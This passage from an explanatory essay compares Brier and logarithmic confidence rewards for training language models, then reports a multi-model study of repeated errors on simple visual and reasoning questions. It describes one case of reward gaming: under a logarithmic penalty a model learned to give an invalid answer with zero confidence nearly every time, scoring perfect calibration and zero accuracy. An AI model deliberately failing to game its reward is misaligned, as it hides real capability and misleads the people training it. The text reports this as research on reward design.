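Another approach, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tests, is to have the model state its confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. On average, claiming certainty earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, claiming no confidence earns 0, and honestly reporting 30% earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, the highest possible reward for that answer. In general, a model that is right with probability p and reports p earns p² on average, so it gains from being both honest and more accurate. This reward teaches the model to attach a usable probability to its best guess rather than to abstain, and each user can then decide which answers to ignore.

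A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it can make deliberate failure the best strategy. With natural logarithms, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. An honest attempt scores higher only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

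*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested the logarithmic and Brier penalties on a toy prediction task that allowed an invalid answer. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which resulted in perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4%, and stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.02.

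A toy task cannot show how training for calibration affects accuracy on hard problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, existing methods improved Qwen3-8B's calibration but lowered its accuracy compared with ordinary reward training. Researchers are still adjusting the approach. For example, *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. Such rewards could lead a model to attach a warning to a mistake it keeps making, provided it can recognize the kinds of problem on which it tends to fail, but they do not supply the right answer.

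### Repeated errors in the leading models

The most direct evidence on consistency in current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. Individual human raters also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group.

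The five most consistent models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. If each model made four attempts at each of the four variants, all 16 would be right an estimated 85.8% of the time on average.

That is a large drop, but much smaller than independent errors would cause. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so with independent errors it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. It had a 2.2% chance of failing once and a 2.1% chance of failing four times in a row on the same question. For all 18 models, the chance of four straight failures was more than half the chance of one.

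Random errors still matter to someone who needs every answer to be right, because one wrong answer makes a whole group of 16 fail. When Kelly and colleagues count failed groups, they attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always fails and half to questions that it sometimes fails.

The repeated errors are often narrow. When one of the top 12 models made an error in a group of four variants, it had usually answered the other three correctly in all six attempts. It therefore had the general skill and failed on one particular picture or wording. Different models also tend to fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once. Polling several models would therefore help less than it might seem. Bay and Yearick cite a similar result for nine models acting as judges, whose errors overlapped so much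 that they were worth only about two independent votes.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency on mathematical and symbolic groups from 55% to 98%, but on visual ones only from 67% to 70%. Another 8% of wrong answers came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition. These look most like the mistakes on Chen Yang's lost problems, which come from applying a method that usually works and overlooking the details of the case.

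The resemblance does not show that reward training causes the repeated errors. Kelly and colleagues tested finished models, which differ in size, data and every stage of training. A weakness in how a model processes images could also produce the same errors without reward training.

The results also suggest that current models rarely abstain, since only 4% of the wrong answers were noncommittal. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the cases the researchers examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so a higher figure could mean better calibration or just a more cautious style.
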